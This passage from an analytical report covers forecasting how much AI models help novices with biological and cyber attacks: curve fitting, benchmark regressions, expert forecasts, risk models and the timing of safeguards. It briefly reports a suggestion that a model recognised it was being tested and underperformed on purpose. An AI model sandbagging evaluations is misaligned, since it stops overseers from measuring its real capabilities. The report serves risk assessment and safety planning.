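| 4 (future) | – | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| 6 (future) | – | 24% | 33% | 19% |

All three curves fit every result to within a percentage point, and they still roughly agree one step past the last tested model. Three steps past it, one curve predicts that a third of people will succeed, while another predicts that fewer than a fifth will.

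As in the earlier Emax example, more participants would hardly help, because the curves are never more than 0.6 points apart at the tested doses. Evaluators could average the three predictions, which gives 25%, but the equal weights would be their own judgment.

Evidence from outside the curve is more useful here, such as results from the arm suggested earlier, in which participants follow an expert's written instructions. A success rate near 20% in that arm would favour the capped curve, and a rate of 60% would count against it.

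Toxicologists face the same problem, mostly in the other direction. They give animals high doses, because the effects of low doses are too rare to see in a few hundred animals, and then extrapolate down to the amounts people meet in food or water. Curves that fit the animal results equally well can give wildly different estimates of the dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk. Regulators often avoid choosing between the curves by using them only to find a dose near the bottom of the tested range that has a small but measurable effect. They take a cautious lower limit for that dose and then apply a fixed rule, such as drawing a straight line down to zero or dividing by a safety factor of 100. AI evaluators could also agree on a fixed rule, such as always planning for the steepest plausible curve that fits. But they would still be extrapolating toward models whose uplift is unknown, whereas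 toxicologists extrapolate toward a dose of zero, which they know causes no extra harm.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose the regression mentioned earlier as a way to avoid running a new trial for every model:

uplift = β₀ + β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Each β is the change in uplift that goes with one more point on that benchmark. Once researchers have estimated the βs from past trials, they can predict a new model's uplift within days of testing it. They would run human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold set in advance. Different dangers would need different benchmarks. For biology, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining graduate-level biology exams with tests of how reliably a model follows instructions. For cyberattacks, they suggest general coding tests and exploit-writing challenges.

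Researchers who project uplift from benchmark scores would still have to forecast those scores for a model that doesn't exist yet. But if the method worked, it would be valuable for a model that has finished training and is weeks from release.

The most obvious obstacle is the shortage of models. With n models and p benchmarks that have nothing to do with uplift, a regression will on average appear to explain p/(n − 1) of the variation. Five irrelevant benchmarks and eight models would give an average R² of about 0.71. Ho and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when they used benchmarks to predict models' time horizons. FrontierMath scores gave an R² of 0.97, but only about ten models had both measurements, and Ho and colleagues warn that such high correlations are easy to get with so little data.

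Scores on different benchmarks also rise together. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of much the same data as theirs, which found that two components explain most of the variance in benchmark scores. The first is general capability, and the second is strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics, a profile common in Claude models. A twentieth benchmark therefore adds very little information, and the regression can't show which benchmarks should get the most weight.

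Suppose that benchmarks A and B have both risen by 10 points with every new model, while uplift has risen by 5. These weights all fit the past perfectly, but they disagree about a new model that gains 10 points on A and none on B:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Predicted gain in uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 points |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 points |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 points |
| 1.5 | −1 | 15 points |

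Information is also lost when a test saturates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared biology results for seven models released between August 2024 and April 2026. One test, a set of long written questions about biological threats, was already saturated by the time of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

The uplift figures cause as much trouble as the benchmarks, because the same model's uplift varies between trials. In their review of past trials, Vaccaro and colleagues list uplift ratios for Sonnet 3.7 of 2.1 and 1.5 for planning and 1.32 for writing a laboratory protocol. The model's benchmark scores are the same in each case, so no weighting of those scores could predict all three ratios. Results differed even more between the two large biology trials of 2025, although their participants used similar models. AI made no measurable difference to completing the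 core laboratory sequence, but in the online trial, Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the average score on one coding task from 16.7% to 77.8%. Researchers therefore need a separate regression for each task, which leaves even fewer models for each regression.

Anthropic's protocol trials allow a crude test of the idea. Anterola and colleagues estimate that Opus 4 scored about 35% on a virology troubleshooting test and Opus 4.5 about 38%. The models' uplift ratios were 1.82 and 1.97, respectively. A line through those two points predicts a ratio of about 2.17 for Opus 4.6, which scored about 42%. That ratio would have been above Anthropic's warning threshold of 2, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

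Two points are far too few to test the method fairly, and the reversal could be chance. Anterola and colleagues also suggest that Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested and performed below its ability. If newer models do this more often, benchmark scores and uplift trials could both understate progress, possibly by different amounts.

A regression on one combined score is more likely to work. Ho and colleagues' combined score predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.85 on models left out of the fit. The median for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, and a few did worse than guessing the average. However, time horizons also measure models working alone, so they are much easier to predict than what a novice will achieve.

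Researchers should also choose some of the models for spot checks in human trials at random, including ones with low predicted uplift. If they run trials mainly when the predicted uplift is high, they will seldom discover a model that helps people far more than predicted from its benchmarks.

### Testing a projection on the newest model

The fair way to test any of these methods is to hide the newest model's result, fit the curve to the older models' results, and write down a prediction with an uncertainty interval before looking. Better still, researchers can publish the prediction before the new model's trial starts.

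Leaving out models at random is an easier test and can be misleading. Ho and colleagues got their R² of 0.85 from a random split, fitting the line to about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. Most models checked this way have both older and newer neighbours in the fit, so the check measures how well the line fills gaps, but a projection has no newer models to fit. Ho and colleagues' separate test from September 2024 is closer to what evaluators need, because it used only earlier models to forecast later ones.

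The test should also predict as far ahead as the real projection. Suppose the researchers who found success rates of 6%, 8%, 11% and 15% had held back the last result and predicted it from the first three. The straight line and the capped curve would each have predicted about 13%, and the logistic curve 14.6%. With 100 people, the actual result of 15% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so all three predictions are consistent with it. A test one step ahead is therefore almost no help in choosing which curve to trust three steps ahead.

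With eight models, researchers can repeat the exercise by predicting the sixth from the first five, the seventh from the first six, and the eighth from the first seven. Three successes are encouraging but not conclusive, because intervals so narrow that they contain the true result only half the time would still contain all three results about 12% of the time.

Organisations recalculate combined benchmark scores as new results arrive, so researchers running the test should use the scores as they stood when the prediction was supposedly made. They should also compare the curve with a very simple forecast, such as "the same uplift as the last model", and use the curve only if it is more accurate.

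Nobody has published a test like this for uplift on a dangerous task. Even the persuasion projection has had only indirect ones.

### How well experts did

Without a tested curve, the obvious alternative is to ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the Active Site trial before the results were in. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete the core sequence of laboratory tasks.

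| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But the groups were small and this was a single trial with only nine successes, so it's weak evidence about who forecasts best. A forecast of no effect would have been closer to the measured uplift than any of the three groups' medians.

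Experts have also underestimated how quickly the models themselves would improve. In an earlier survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A panel then made the opposite mistake, expecting too much practical help from models that had already made that progress. Someone who relied on expert judgment for both steps might have got a reasonable answer because the errors cancelled, but that wouldn't be a reason to trust the next forecast made this way.

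After they learned the trial's results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%. That range measures how much the forecasters agreed, and isn't a prediction interval. In an arm of 77 people, only exactly five successes would give a rate inside it, which would happen less than 20% of the time even if the true rate were 7%.

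The 2026 forecast of 7% also looks low now. The forecasters made it before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis, which suggests that 2026 models would help more. A new trial could still find little uplift, but 7% is barely above the control arm's result in 2025.

Experts are probably most useful for questions that evaluators can't answer from the data, such as how likely a curve is to have a ceiling and where it would be. Evaluators can use the experts' answers to set weights for the different curves, and rely less on experts whose earlier predictions were wrong.

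### From uplift to risk

A forecast of uplift is still not a forecast of harm. Murray and colleagues calculate the risk from one kind of attack by multiplying four quantities:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Most uplift trials measure only part of the third quantity because they cover just a few of an attack's steps, and a bottleneck at any other step can keep the total risk low. Anterola and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes complete a step in any of several ways. Their chance of completing it is then higher than it would be with any single method, so a trial that tests only one method will underestimate that chance.

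The added risk depends partly on who gains the ability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped people plan attacks. The number of people worldwide with the necessary ability would rise elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. The risk would rise less because most of the newly capable people come from large groups whose members, by Righetti's estimate, are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with PhDs. Even the sevenfold rise assumes that people in those groups would become twice as likely to attempt one.

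The ranges are very wide. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers gave similar but somewhat lower figures, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how different trial results would change their estimates of outbreak risk. The median forecaster put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, where "major" means at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. If half of the AI arm succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. The fivefold uplift in the first scenario therefore only about doubled the forecast risk. One likely reason is that "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots.

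These answers let us compare uncertainty about the shape of the curve with uncertainty about the starting risk. Suppose the invented success rates of 19% and 33% at dose 6 came from a repeat of that trial, with 5% of the control arm succeeding. Interpolating between the forecasters' answers gives outbreak risks of about 0.6% and 0.9%, so the shape of the curve changes the risk by a factor of about 1.5. The forecasters disagreed far more about the starting risk. In the first survey, a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. They agreed more closely in the follow-up survey, after seeing the results and one another's forecasts.

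A better dose-response curve would greatly improve the estimate of uplift but only slightly improve the estimate of total risk. It would still help people who disagree about the baseline risk, because they could agree that a given model doubles that risk, whatever it was before.

For cyberattacks, the number of attempts may matter more than the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model able to complete UK AISI's 32-step corporate attack would add about $68 billion a year in harm. About 73% of that would come from common, cheap crimes such as phishing, so a trial of whether people can break into a network would miss most of this harm. These estimates are illustrative because they depend on the paper's assumptions about attack volumes and success rates. The survey behind *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also relied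 on the judgment of nine cybersecurity experts.

Researchers can check cyber estimates against the real attacks that companies and police record every year. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't change, the model is wrong. Anterola and colleagues stress that biology has no such check. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can compare a predicted success rate with a real one, even after interviewing more experts.

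Safeguards act on several of the four quantities at once. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, the median expert thought the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The median forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round refusals and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast assumes that these safeguards work. Anterola and colleagues calculate that, to keep the added harm from a highly capable cyber model below $1 billion a year, access restrictions would have to cut attackers' exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open public access. They don't claim that any existing system achieves this.

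### Setting a date for safeguards

In lessons drawn for METR, Righetti distinguishes when companies need to start developing safeguards from when those safeguards have to work reliably. A projection is much better suited to deciding when to start.

Suppose a company decides that it needs stronger safeguards once 25% of novices can complete a certain task, and that capability rises by one dose every six months. The three curves fitted earlier give these dates, counted from the release of the newest model in the trial:

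| Curve | Dose at which success reaches 25% | Months after the newest tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 4.9 | 11 |
| Straight line | 6.5 | 21 |
| Curve capped at 20% | never | never |

If the safeguards take six months to build and test, the company should start within five months of the newest model's release to be ready for the earliest projected date. But a trial takes time to run and analyse. If the results arrive six months after the release, only five months remain, and the company would already be a month late.

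Acting on the earliest date makes sense because, as with false alarms in a trial, erring on the side of caution does less harm. Safeguards that arrive too early cost money and may block some legitimate requests. METR's post argues that early use also helps developers block fewer of those requests, since they can learn from customers and from people who try to break the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues propose a similarly cautious threshold for biology, based on the 90th percentile of simulated outcomes rather than the median. They say that nobody could apply it today because the estimates it needs for the hardest steps don't exist.

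The company should revise the date as evidence comes in. If the next model's result falls above all three curves, the company should bring the work forward. If it falls near the capped curve, the company can wait a little longer but should not cancel the work, because the three curves' predictions for that model are only 3 points apart.

The projection could justify having no safeguards only if the capped curve were right, and the trial can't establish that. A company that wanted to go without safeguards would have to test the actual model before release. If the true success rate with that model were 19%, showing that it was below 25% would take about 500 people, all using that model. A test of that size would have a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model with a true rate of 25% and a 95% chance of passing this one.
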